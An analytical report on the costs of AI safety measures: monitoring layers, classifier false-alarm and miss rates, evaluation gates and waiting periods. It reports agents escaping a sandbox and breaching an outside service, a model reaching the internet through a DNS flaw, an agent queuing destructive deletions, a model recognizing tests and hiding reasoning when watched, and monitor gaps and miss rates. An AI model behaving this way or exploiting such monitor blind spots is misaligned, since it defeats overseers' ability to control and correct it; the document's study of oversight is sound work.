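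### How OpenAI monitors its models

Before the July incident, OpenAI monitored mainly internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. Leaving out work that looked less dangerous saved computing power. But the incident began in internal cybersecurity evaluations, where the monitors for misaligned behavior were not running, according to Diario TI.

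The system that OpenAI has built since then spends little computing on most activity and more on whatever looks suspicious. In OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), from October, it has four layers, followed by human responders:

- Activation probes, which are small detectors, look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, even at the price of false alarms.
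- A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
- An investigative agent can read the agent's full history and run code in an isolated environment to work out what happened. One kind looks for security incidents that need a response, and another for misbehavior worth studying.
- For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

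The probes may miss new kinds of misbehavior, so OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. If the probes flagged a hypothetical 10% of activity, the reviewer would see 14.5% in total. But activity from frontier training runs and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, bypasses the probes and goes straight to the reviewer, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. For the same amount of activity, the reviewer would then have about seven times as much to read as in the example.

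Monitoring coverage has also grown. In August OpenAI required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for models at or above the level of its GPT-5.6 Sol, and of all use of Astra with tools. According to Diario TI, by October the system covered every training run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as Astra, most work by models that OpenAI ranks above GPT-5.5 Thinking, and all internal Codex traffic.

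OpenAI's monitoring already starts during training, so an end-of-training trigger would add almost nothing to its monitoring costs. The trigger would add more for a developer that now starts monitoring only when a model is widely used or released.

A faster response gives a model less time to do damage. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags a concern. For the most serious alerts, its safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. A system called Control Room can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家. It is part of the software that runs the models, so OpenAI's researchers don't have to build a shutdown switch into each experiment. If every step takes its full time, the output stops about an hour after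 the concern is flagged.

When OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident, the system alerted security staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today. OpenAI also described a live case in September, when a model in training reached the internet through a flaw in the settings for DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused some of its training.

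The live case is better evidence than the replay. OpenAI built the new monitors after studying the July incident, so they would be expected to catch it in a replay. No outsider has published a check of the replay.

### What the 20% figure means for research speed

OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring takes computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference being monitored, and that the share varies a lot between training and evaluation workloads. Some reports have made this overhead sound much larger. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes it as dedicating "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster" to policing other models. That would be close to true only if the cluster did nothing except inference and OpenAI monitored all of it.

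If a research cluster monitors half of its inference at a 20% overhead, monitoring adds 10% to the cluster's inference computing. If inference takes 40% of the cluster's total computing and training takes the rest, monitoring adds only 4% to the total.

A 10% overhead can slow research by less than 10%. With a fixed number of chips, it cuts useful inference by about 9%, because work that took 100 units of compute now takes 110. If inference were the only thing limiting research, research would also slow by about 9%. If other things matter too, such as researchers' time or training runs, a 1% cut in inference might slow research by only 0.3%, and the 10% overhead would slow it by just under 3%. Both response rates (research slowing by 1% or 0.3% for each 1% cut in inference) are invented, because developers do not publish the real one.

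Researchers also drop their least promising experiments first, so a 9% cut in inference probably reduces the value of their experiments by less than 9%. Monitoring can cause delays as well as use computing power. Researchers hardly notice monitoring that runs alongside the agent, but a check that has to finish before each action slows every action.

A safeguard that never locks anyone out can delay research more than one that does. A developer that works 3% slower all year loses about 10 days of progress. Under the earlier assumptions, a 14-day wait sets progress back 1.4 days, so four such waits a year add up to less than six days.

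The trigger accounts for only part of that overhead. If the developer would have started monitoring the model at release anyway, the trigger adds only the overhead between the end of training and release. At a 3% slowdown, starting two months earlier adds a little under two days of delay.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, an OpenAI spokesperson described the overhead as a cost of internal research. eWeek reports that OpenAI will not pass it on to customers directly. Researchers therefore have fewer chips for experiments, unless the company buys more.

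Some of that computing also produces evidence the developer would want anyway. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment among the company's ways of measuring how its models behave, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. A developer that needs this evidence to decide whether a model is ready for wider use would otherwise have to pay for it separately.

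The August estimate may already be too low. It describes a system that ran lightweight probes first, but frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic now go straight to the reviewer, which uses more compute. More efficient reviewer models could bring the overhead back down, so calculations that use the 20% figure should also try higher and lower values.

### False alarms

Anthropic has published false-alarm rates for auto mode's classifier, which it ran on 10,000 actions that its employees' agents had taken. The fast first check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second check cut this to 0.4%.

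Adding the second check also raised the miss rate. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the first check alone missed 6.6%, and the two together missed 17%. The sample is small, and the true miss rate for the two together could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. But the direction of the trade-off is clear, so a developer that reports few false alarms should also report how many dangerous actions it misses.

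How much a false alarm slows work depends on what happens next. In auto mode the agent gets an explanation and usually finds another way to do the task, so the delay is one retry. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, include at least one blocked action, and takes this as a sign that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. The figure doesn't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones, so it isn't enough to support that conclusion.

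At OpenAI, a false alarm at the highest level brings in three teams for up to half an hour. If one person from each team spends the full 30 minutes, that takes an hour and a half of staff time. For large training runs, an interruption matters far more than the staff time. If the teams can't rule out a problem and pause a run on 10,000 chips for two hours, the run loses 20,000 chip-hours, though other work may be able to use some of them.

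The number of alerts also grows with use, but the number of people who can judge them does not. At Anthropic's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, agents taking a million harmless actions a day would set off 4,000 alerts. No developer can have people review that many, which is why OpenAI's investigative agents look at suspicious activity first. A developer can reduce interruptions by using more computing, but this raises the overhead.

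### Agents that run for hours without anyone watching

Approval steps cause more delay as agents work for longer, because an agent can wait hours for an answer that takes its user seconds to give. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that a user who has to approve every action can't start a large task and walk away. If an agent asks a question at 1 a.m. and its user reads it at 9, the company loses eight hours of that agent's work. A rule that causes little delay when engineers are there to answer could take away much of the benefit of running agents overnight.

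Automatic checks can interrupt long runs. According to Anthropic, auto mode hands control back to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, or ends the process if no user is present. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions and there were no real violations, a run would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 actions on average. A task of 200 actions would almost never reach that limit, but an agent that works for days could reach it routinely, and the developer would then have to raise the limit, improve the classifier or keep someone on call.

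Long runs also make late detection more dangerous. OpenAI's reviewer checks frontier training runs and Codex traffic at the end of each turn, and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. A turn can last hours if the agent doesn't hand back control, so OpenAI is moving to checks at least every 30 minutes, according to NDTV Profit. More frequent checks use more computing power, and even then an agent can delete data or send it out of the company within a few minutes, which a pause 35 seconds after the order does not undo.

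Safeguards that act before the agent does are better suited to such cases, and they sometimes save research time as well as using it up. Anthropic describes a long-running session in which Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. Auto mode stopped it. Such a mistake could waste more computing than the classifier uses in a long time, though Anthropic gave no figures for either.

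The low-overhead rules also miss things that testing has not yet measured. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't confidently measure how much its monitoring of internal coding agents misses in open-ended real use, according to IT Brief UK. When Apollo Research attacked auto mode with invented scenarios, the classifier missed 12% of them, and it still missed 7% after Anthropic's fixes. Anthropic considers those attacks more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% figure is not an estimate of the miss rate in normal use, but it does show that a model trying to get past the checks would sometimes succeed.

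A developer can reduce this risk by combining different kinds of checks. Anthropic's classifier ignores the agent's stated reasons so that they cannot lead it to a bad decision, while OpenAI's reviewer reads the agent's reasoning and can detect a plan before the agent acts on it. Running both would catch more, but would add more overhead than either company's published figures suggest.

The overhead will rise further if agents do a larger share of the research. In the example of the half-monitored cluster, overhead is 10% of inference computing. If nearly all the cluster's inference involved agents with tools, and the developer monitored all of it, the overhead would approach 20%, even if monitoring the same amount of inference took no more computing than before. Agents' share of the work is already growing fast, so an estimate based on last year's share will probably be too low.

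## Evaluation gates before internal use

An evaluation gate keeps a new model away from staff until it has passed a set of tests and someone with authority has approved it. Monitoring adds a small overhead for as long as staff use a model, whereas a gate causes all of its delay before they can start using it. The length of that delay depends less on the total amount of testing than on how much of it can't begin until the model is finished.

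### What a heavy gate contains

A heavy gate begins with tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a well-defended network. Some tests run automatically, and others need specialists to test the model by hand. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes automated tests that can keep up with frequent model updates, and "deep dives" in which experts check that those tests measure the right things. Developers rarely publish how long this step takes. In 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports that OpenAI had cut its safety reviews sharply since GPT-4. OpenAI's head of preparedness said that automation had helped the company strike a good balance.

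Alignment tests come next. OpenAI, for example, tests whether its agents bypass explicit refusals, hide obstacles from users, expose sensitive data or carry out unauthorized requests from other agents. The only published length for such a review before internal use is 24 hours, at Anthropic.

The developer then tests the safeguards by having people or models try to escape the sandbox and get past the monitors. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI recommended in September repeating these tests with checkpoints from frontier training runs and attacking every service a model could reach during training. Most of this work can therefore happen before training ends. No developer appears to have published how long it takes.

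Outside review varies most in length. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some independent testers said in July they were getting days with a new model, when they used to get weeks. At the other extreme, Apollo Research is placing a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting their developer, whether tests or internal use show models trying to do this, and whether their reasoning would reveal such a plan. No model has to wait for the result, so this review is not a gate.

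The developer next writes a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the model is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows what one might look like. Its argument about misaligned models consists of eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that existing protections would probably limit the damage from known faults. The report supports each claim separately, so a reviewer can reject one without judging the whole argument.

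The last step is sign-off. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The company has proposed a stricter arrangement for training runs, in which several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case and any one of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

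### The critical path

A gate delays internal use by the length of its critical path, the longest chain of steps that must be done in sequence. In a hypothetical example, a developer needs 7 days for capability tests, 5 for alignment tests, 4 for safeguard tests, 14 for outside review, 4 to write the safety case and 1 for sign-off. Done one after another, these steps take 35 days.

Most of the gates can overlap. Outside reviewers can work while the developer runs its own tests, and alignment tests can run at the same time as capability tests. Safeguard tests have to follow capability tests, because the developer needs to know what the model can do before judging whether the safeguards would stop it. The safety case depends on all the results, and sign-off depends on the safety case. The longest chain is then outside review, safety case and sign-off, which takes 19 days. Halving the time for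 capability tests would not shorten the total, because the developer would still be waiting for the outside reviewers.

The developer can shorten the chain further by testing checkpoints during training and testing the finished model only to confirm the results. The table compares the two schedules.

| Step (assumed durations) | Days after training if no step starts earlier | Days after training if most work uses checkpoints |
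|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | 7 | 1 |
| Alignment tests | 5 | 2 |
| Safeguard tests | 4 | 1 |
| Outside review | 14 | 2 |
| Safety case | 4 | 1 |
| Sign-off | 1 | 1 |
| **Delay, one step at a time** | **35** | **8** |
| **Delay, steps overlapping** | **19** | **4** |

Researchers can use the previous model while they wait. If that model speeds up research by a factor of 1.8 and the new one by a factor of 2, as before, the 35-day gate sets research back by 3.5 days, the 19-day gate by 1.9 and the 4-day gate by 0.4. Testing during training increases the total work, because the developer runs the full set of tests on a checkpoint and then repeats some of them.

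This works less well for some tests. If an agent has to work on one project for a week, running a hundred copies of the test at once gives more results, but they still take a week. Outside reviewers also need time to learn how a new model behaves, though early access to checkpoints helps. Some abilities appear only at the end of training. Anthropic says one limit of its risk assessment is that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

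If the final checks on one model in five find a problem that the checkpoints lacked, and the developer then needs the full 19 days on top of the two it took to find the problem, the average delay rises from 4 days to 7.4. The models that surprise testers are also likely to be the ones that speed up research most. If a new model doubled the company's pace, as Anthropic staff's estimates implied for Claude Mythos Preview, a 21-day gate would set research back by 10.5 days.

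### What OpenAI and Anthropic do now

On 18 November, OpenAI set out stage-by-stage safeguards, including safety cases for which it requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. OpenAI says these measures slow its releases but let it proceed with more confidence, according to IT之家. A developer has little reason to invent such a delay, although OpenAI was under public pressure to look careful. The statement is about releases, so it does not show that the measures also slow research.

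OpenAI's September guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, propose that a developer should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. This is earlier than an end-of-training trigger would apply. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behavior that nobody predicted.

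The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express points out, so a developer that followed them would still have to write a new argument for internal use. During training, the developer can argue that the sandbox keeps the model from doing harm. Once staff give the model wider access, most of that argument no longer applies, and the developer has to show that the model behaves well or that monitors would stop it in time. Alignment results and monitoring records from training would still count as evidence.

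OpenAI's framework already requires safeguards during development for the company's most dangerous models, those at the Critical level, whatever it plans to do with them. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach that level, because with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. For OpenAI's models at that level, a rule requiring safeguards from the end of training would largely repeat what the company has already promised.

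Anthropic has published the clearest figure for how long a gate before internal use lasts. It introduced a 24-hour alignment review for Claude Mythos Preview before using the model more widely as an agent inside the company, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The model's system card has a section on the review that covers its setup, findings and limitations. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of the card, the review team came from the company's alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and security staff. Anthropic made an early version of the model available to staff on 24 February, after a successful review, and published the card six weeks later.

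The unsigned notes *claude mythos preview* add that the team ran about 12 light assessments in parallel. In one, testers tried to get the model to steal its own weights. Another checked whether it deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and a third replayed a week of real requests to the company's coding agents. If that is right, the critical path was only a day long because no assessment had to wait for another.

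Even if all research had stopped for those 24 hours, Anthropic would have lost one day. With the previous model available, it would have lost at most half a day, based on staff estimates of how much Mythos Preview helped them. But a day leaves no time for week-long tasks or for outsiders to study the model, so this is a lower limit on the delay from a heavy gate, not a typical value. The company has kept a review of this kind, since its August report has a section on the process.

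A short review of an early version can't establish that later versions are safe. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Anthropic noted that nearly all of the severe incidents it recorded with Mythos Preview involved earlier internal versions, and that the final model was much improved. Staff who get a model early may therefore be working with the version most likely to misbehave.

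### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026, but the model did not pass its release gate. In internal tests, it did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). OpenAI later confirmed that it had postponed the release to have more time to meet its safety criteria, according to *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (Exame, 2026).

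GPT-6.1 did not reach the public in October. On 17 November OpenAI released two successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, for professional use and building into other products, and on 23 November it began offering a version of Sol in ChatGPT. It is unclear from the reports whether GPT-6.2 is a corrected GPT-6.1 or a separate model, and whether staff kept using GPT-6.1 in the meantime.

Customers got a new Astra model 17 to 47 days later than planned, depending on when in October OpenAI had meant to release GPT-6.1. The gate did not cause all of that delay. According to IT之家, OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after the DNS incident in September.

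A gate with the same standard at the end of training would have kept GPT-6.1 from OpenAI's researchers too. At the same assumed speeds, 17 to 47 days without the model would have set research back by 1.7 to 4.7 days, several times the delay from a 4-day gate that a model passes. Estimates of how much a gate delays research should therefore include the chance of failure. If one model in ten fails and takes 30 days to repair, failures add an average of 3 days to every gate.

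### Too few testers, and too many models to test

The shortage of testers is the most practical objection. Axios reports shorter testing times and describes outside researchers who share a single connection to an unreleased model, quickly reach their usage limits and cannot finish a thorough evaluation. Harder tests are also expensive. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, received a request for a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious unpublished software vulnerabilities. Its chief executive said that one such vulnerability can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would have to bid against the governments of Russia and North Korea.

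Developers could fix part of this themselves, since they decide how much access testers get and how early. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testing periods are short and access is limited because the arrangement is voluntary and testers have to stay on good terms with the companies they test. OpenAI's recent agreements go further, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyze models during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This kind of work doesn't lengthen the development schedule.

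Apollo's team of six for four months amounts to 24 person-months. If five developers each trained four major models a year, and each model needed a review that large, the reviews would take 40 people working full-time. Anthropic alone has moved more than 100 employees to safety projects, so frontier developers could pay for 40 reviewers. It would be harder to find 40 who have the skills and are independent of the developers they assess.

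OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the working time its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. Some of the increase came from new hires and some from researchers who moved from other work.

A related worry is that every checkpoint could need its own gate. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi reports that Anthropic released Opus 4.8 only six weeks after Opus 4.7 and skipped some manual tests because Mythos, a more capable model, had already gone through them. He understood the decision but thought the company should keep up the habit of testing.

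More frequent gates need not slow research much more, provided researchers can use each checkpoint as soon as it passes. Suppose that over a year, a developer's models go from speeding up research 1.8 times to speeding it up 2 times. If the improvement comes in one step, a 4-day gate sets research back by 0.4 days. If it comes in 12 equal steps, each with a 4-day gate, the total setback is still about 0.4 days, because each new checkpoint is only slightly better than the one researchers already have. However, the testers would have to run their tests 12 times instead of once.

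A developer can save testers' time by using a short gate for small updates and a full one for large advances, but it needs a rule for telling the two apart. OpenAI's leaders have proposed capability thresholds at which developers would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. The thresholds would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Developers can calculate perplexity quickly for any checkpoint, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A gate triggered by perplexity alone could therefore fail to account for much of what a model gains in the last phase of training.

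### Models that recognize tests

If a model behaves well only because it knows it is being tested, passing a gate proves little. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that Astra recognized tests about half the time and wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. This account comes from a podcast that argues for slowing AI development, but anyone designing a gate still has to decide what to do when the tests are inconclusive.

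The delay depends heavily on that choice. If the developer gives staff the model unless testers find a danger, an inconclusive result adds no delay. If it holds the model back until testers show that it is safe, the same result could keep the model from staff for months, until someone invents a better test. Two people who agree on every test and its duration can still give estimates of the delay that differ tenfold, because they assume different rules for inconclusive results.

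OpenAI has some evidence that tests remain useful. In one of its studies, models that often reasoned about how they were being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. One would expect the opposite if they behaved better because they were being tested. Models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so a developer can use such scores to compare models, even if it cannot trust them as absolute measures.

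That suggests a gate with a relative standard, requiring a new model to do at least as well as the previous one, which the developer has already observed in months of real work. This approach is weakest for abilities that the previous model lacked. The developer must also constantly update the tests, since a scenario that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Replaying real requests, as Anthropic reportedly did, avoids some of this work. OpenAI has also suggested that developers track how often a model recognizes tests and stop the process when the rate passes a set limit, according to The Indian Express. A strict limit would increase the expected delay by adding a new way to fail the gate.

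### Should safety cases set the pace?

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress and wants to slow it, mainly objects that safety cases would slow developers too little. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticizes a scheme in which a company must halt development unless it convinces outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape control.

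Westover's central argument is that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would therefore rely on judgement, under heavy commercial pressure to let development continue, and companies would carry on as before with the auditors' approval. The scheme also does nothing to prevent the theft of a company's algorithms, and it postpones any slowdown until the danger is close, when there may be too little time to stop. He thinks it could also pause development for so long that an adversary gets ahead.

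Convincing evidence that a model is honest is hard to get. Suppose reviewers think there is a 20% chance that a model is secretly pursuing its own goals, and want to get that down to 1%. They need evidence about 25 times as likely to appear if the model is honest as if it is not. A test that an honest model always passes and a deceptive one passes half the time provides a ratio of only 2, and repeating it helps little if a deceptive model that passes once would pass every time. *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety* makes the general point that believing a model is probably fine is much easier than becoming very confident of it.

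Westover's objection is strongest when safety cases are the only brake on AI development, which a gate before internal use doesn't have to be. If the developer also secures its weights, monitors its agents and limits what they can reach, a mistaken approval does less damage. Westover also calls risk assessment important for deciding how fast to go. In August his group, the AI Futures Project, wrote in *How to pace the US frontier* that a well-implemented risk-based system would be ideal, but that subjective assessments make it vulnerable to malicious or incompetent governments.

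His colleague Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports Amodei's proposal that companies complete a risk assessment each time they start training a new frontier model or deploying one internally. He also supports mandatory outside testing and wants the government to be able to block internal use, although he expects disputes over its judgements. The group's disagreement with Amodei is therefore about whether such assessments should determine the pace of development. It prefers rules that don't require judging a particular model, such as caps on computing for AI research and fixed waiting periods.

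## Waiting periods before a new model is used for research

A fixed waiting period requires no judgment about a particular model, because it ends on a set date. A 14-day wait lasts 14 days whatever testers think of the model, while an evaluation gate can open after a day or stay shut for months if the model fails. The delay from a waiting period is therefore easier to forecast. It is also a weaker safeguard on its own, since staff can start using the model when the time is up, even if nobody has shown that it is safe.

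If a developer runs a waiting period and a testing gate at the same time, the total delay is the length of the longer one, and adding the two together would count some days twice. If the tests take 19 days, a 14-day wait adds no delay. If the developer did most of the testing on checkpoints and needs only 4 days of tests at the end, the same wait adds 10 days.

A wait also takes some pressure off testers, because finishing early would not make the model available any sooner. But the shortest proposed waits leave little time for outside testing. The European Union's code of practice treats 20 business days, or four weeks, as the appropriate minimum for most evaluations, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. A 14-day wait contains only 10 business days. METR got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before its release in 2025 and spent three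 weeks actively testing it. A two-week wait is long enough for work like that only if the testers have already studied earlier checkpoints.

### Five versions, from ten days to release day

Anthropic's 14-day rule, announced on 30 November 2026, is the only one of the five that a developer has adopted. It bars only capability research. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the announcement.

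Amodei wants a law requiring a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days for frontier models with significantly greater capabilities. A government agency could extend it substantially. Global News interprets the gap between 14 and 60 days as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors.

Anna Wang published a more detailed design nearly three weeks before Anthropic's announcement. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a legal minimum wait, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90, during which staff could use a new checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait would lengthen because newer models have faults that take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many agents work together, when a task lasts for days, or when a model keeps memories between tasks.

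In August, the AI Futures Project suggested a much longer lag, under which developers could use models for AI research only if the models had been trained at least nine months earlier. The group also mentions a more complicated alternative, capping the capability-index score of any model used for such research.

Under Jacob Brinton's rule, developers could use only models that they had already released to the public, so the wait would last from a model's internal debut until its release rather than for a fixed number of days.

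| Version | Length | Start of the clock | Forbidden until then | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial | 14 days | End of training, as Anthropic dates it | Capability research | No outside body named |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first | End of training | Capability research | A government agency could extend the wait |
| annawang | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | The day an auditor receives the checkpoint's fingerprint | Everything except safety testing | The auditor |
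| AI Futures Project | About nine months | End of training | AI research, ideally with some exceptions | Auditors with wide access inside the company |
| Brinton | Until public release | Not needed | Internal use | Anyone can see the release date |

Two known gaps between internal use and release give a sense of how long Brinton's rule would last. The gap was six months for GPT-4. For Claude Mythos Preview, it was about four months until the release of a public model of the same tier.

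A developer could shorten that wait by releasing the model sooner. This is the attraction of Brinton's rule, because the public would see each model before it started to speed up the developer's own research. It is also the rule's main weakness, because a developer that would otherwise hold a model back out of caution has a strong reason to release it early. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from the public for that reason, and under the rule its own researchers could not have used the model either.

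AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues against holding models back from the public unless the developer also delays development and internal use. A nine-month lag before research use would usually meet that condition. The AI Futures Project expects that models would then typically reach the public before their developers used them for research, and it thinks this would help society respond.

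### Dating the wait and deciding which models it covers

Under its own rule, Anthropic decides when training has ended. In annawang's design, a developer sends the auditor a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the model's weights. Any change to the weights produces a different hash, so the auditor can tell which checkpoint has started its wait without seeing the model. The developer has no reason to send the hash late, because that would only delay its staff's use of the checkpoint.

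Further training of a checkpoint does not count as using it, so a developer can file copies throughout training and start a separate waiting period for each. A hash cannot show that nobody ran the model during that period, so the auditor would also need records of who loaded the weights and when.

A stricter version would forbid training the next checkpoint until the current one had finished its wait. annawang rejects it for two reasons. Developers would save fewer checkpoints for testing, since each one would stop the training run. They would also keep inventing better training methods during the pauses and apply them all at once afterwards, so capability would rise in sudden jumps. The stricter version would also slow development far more, because it would halt training and not just one use of the trained model.

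The rules also need to define what counts as a new model. Anthropic's rule covers models that advance the frontier, and the law Amodei wants would cover those with significantly greater capabilities. Both wordings could let a developer improve a model in steps that are each too small to count. If a developer made its model 1% better every week, and only a 5% improvement over the previous version triggered a wait, no version would ever have to wait, even though the model would be about 68% better after a year.

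The auditor-registered design closes this loophole by comparing each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait. In the example, the fifth weekly update would trigger a new wait. Once any checkpoint qualifies, the rule covers its whole model family. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty, and the rule would not apply to models below a minimum capability level.

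There is also an exception for emergencies. If a harmful model is already causing damage and the developer has just trained one that could counter it, the auditor can authorize early use of only that checkpoint and only for that incident. A public body then confirms or revokes the decision. Without this exception, the waiting period could delay repairing a faulty model by as long as it delays research.

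### The exemption for safety work

Anthropic's rule exempts safety research, so someone has to decide whether each project is safety research or capability research. The exemption lets testers run a new model, which they must do to examine it, and gives safety researchers a two-week head start with each one. But the AI Futures Project expects a regulator to find the distinction very hard to draw, because developers know far more about their own work than the regulator does and most research will probably be a mixture of both.

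Reward hacking is when a model finds ways to score well in training without doing the task. A developer could sincerely call a project to stop it safety work, because the project makes the model more honest. But it also makes training more effective, which improves the next model's capabilities.

Labeling capability research as safety research to exempt it from a waiting period reduces both the delay to research and the benefit of the wait. If a 14-day wait would set research back by 1.4 days, and a quarter of capability research continues under a safety label, the setback falls to about one day. A developer that reports a very short delay may have written a broad exemption.

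Dropping the exemption would remove the need to define safety research, but it would slow the people trying to make the new model safe. The AI Futures Project prefers to keep exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, and to drop them if they prove too complicated or too easy to abuse. It also describes a way to discourage abuse of the safety exemption, in which a developer would set aside a share of its computing for safety research and publish the code and results. A developer that used this share for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. The group would start with about 5% of computing, which is small enough that using all of it for capability research would do no great harm, and raise the share to about 25% once the arrangement worked.

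Publication might lead researchers to avoid the company's best production code and methods for fear of revealing them, which would make their safety work less relevant to the models that matter. The group proposes letting auditors approve the removal of sensitive details case by case, while making sure that any advance in capabilities still gets published.

### Can outsiders verify the wait?

Tech Trenches doubts that anyone outside Anthropic can tell whether the company follows its 14-day rule. According to the post, Amodei writes in his essay that an evaluator could judge the line between safety and capability work, but does not mention anyone checking the 14 days, recording which jobs used the new model or publishing such a record. The blogger compares the rule to the written instructions he gives his coding agents, and says one agent twice did something he had forbidden in capital letters.

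As a remedy, Anthropic could block the new model's weights on the computing clusters used for capability research and let an outsider inspect the access records. The company already has restricted clusters for its most sensitive models, so this may not need much new engineering. But a researcher could still use the model elsewhere by labeling the work as safety research, so an evaluator would again have to judge the work's purpose.

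METR has had an arrangement with Anthropic since October and could act as a checker for the company. However, thezvi reports that the evaluators now working inside AI companies are not getting the full employee-like access the companies promised, because they have intellectual property to protect. The AI Futures Project is more hopeful and thinks auditors with extensive access could learn, after some trial and error, to recognize when a model is helping with AI research.

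A ban on all uses except testing, as annawang proposes, is easier to verify because an auditor has far fewer legitimate uses to tell apart. About the same amount of capability research is lost, but other work is lost too, because security staff, product engineers and employees who would otherwise be trying the model out in their own work also have to wait. Faults are also found later.

### The cost of 14, 60 and 90 days

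Under the formula for withholding a model, the progress lost to a wait equals the length of the wait multiplied by the share of the research pace that depends on the new model. The table gives this loss in days of progress, assuming that the wait covers all research and that researchers keep using models that have finished their waits.

| Length of wait | One ordinary step (pace rises from 1.8 to 2) | One big step that doubles the pace | A doubling spread over many small steps |
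|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.4 | 7 | 10 |
| 60 days | 6 | 30 | 42 |
| 90 days | 9 | 45 | 62 |

The figures in the first column are reliable for a 14-day wait but too low for the longer ones. Anthropic has been finishing a new model every month or two, so during a 90-day wait the next model, and perhaps the one after, would also be finished and waiting. Researchers would be two or three models behind the newest one, and the loss would come from that whole gap.

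The last column allows for this. If the speed-up rises in many small steps, each with its own wait of *W* days, each step costs *W* times the proportion by which it raises the pace. Adding up these small losses gives approximately

*W* × ln(*s*₂/*s*₁),

where *s*₁ is the speed-up when the rule begins, *s*₂ is the speed-up at some later date, and ln is the natural logarithm. For a doubling, the logarithm is 0.69, so a 14-day wait costs about 10 days and a 90-day wait about 62. The approximation runs slightly high for long waits. If the doubling took a year, the losses would be about 39 days for a 60-day wait and 57 for a 90-day wait.

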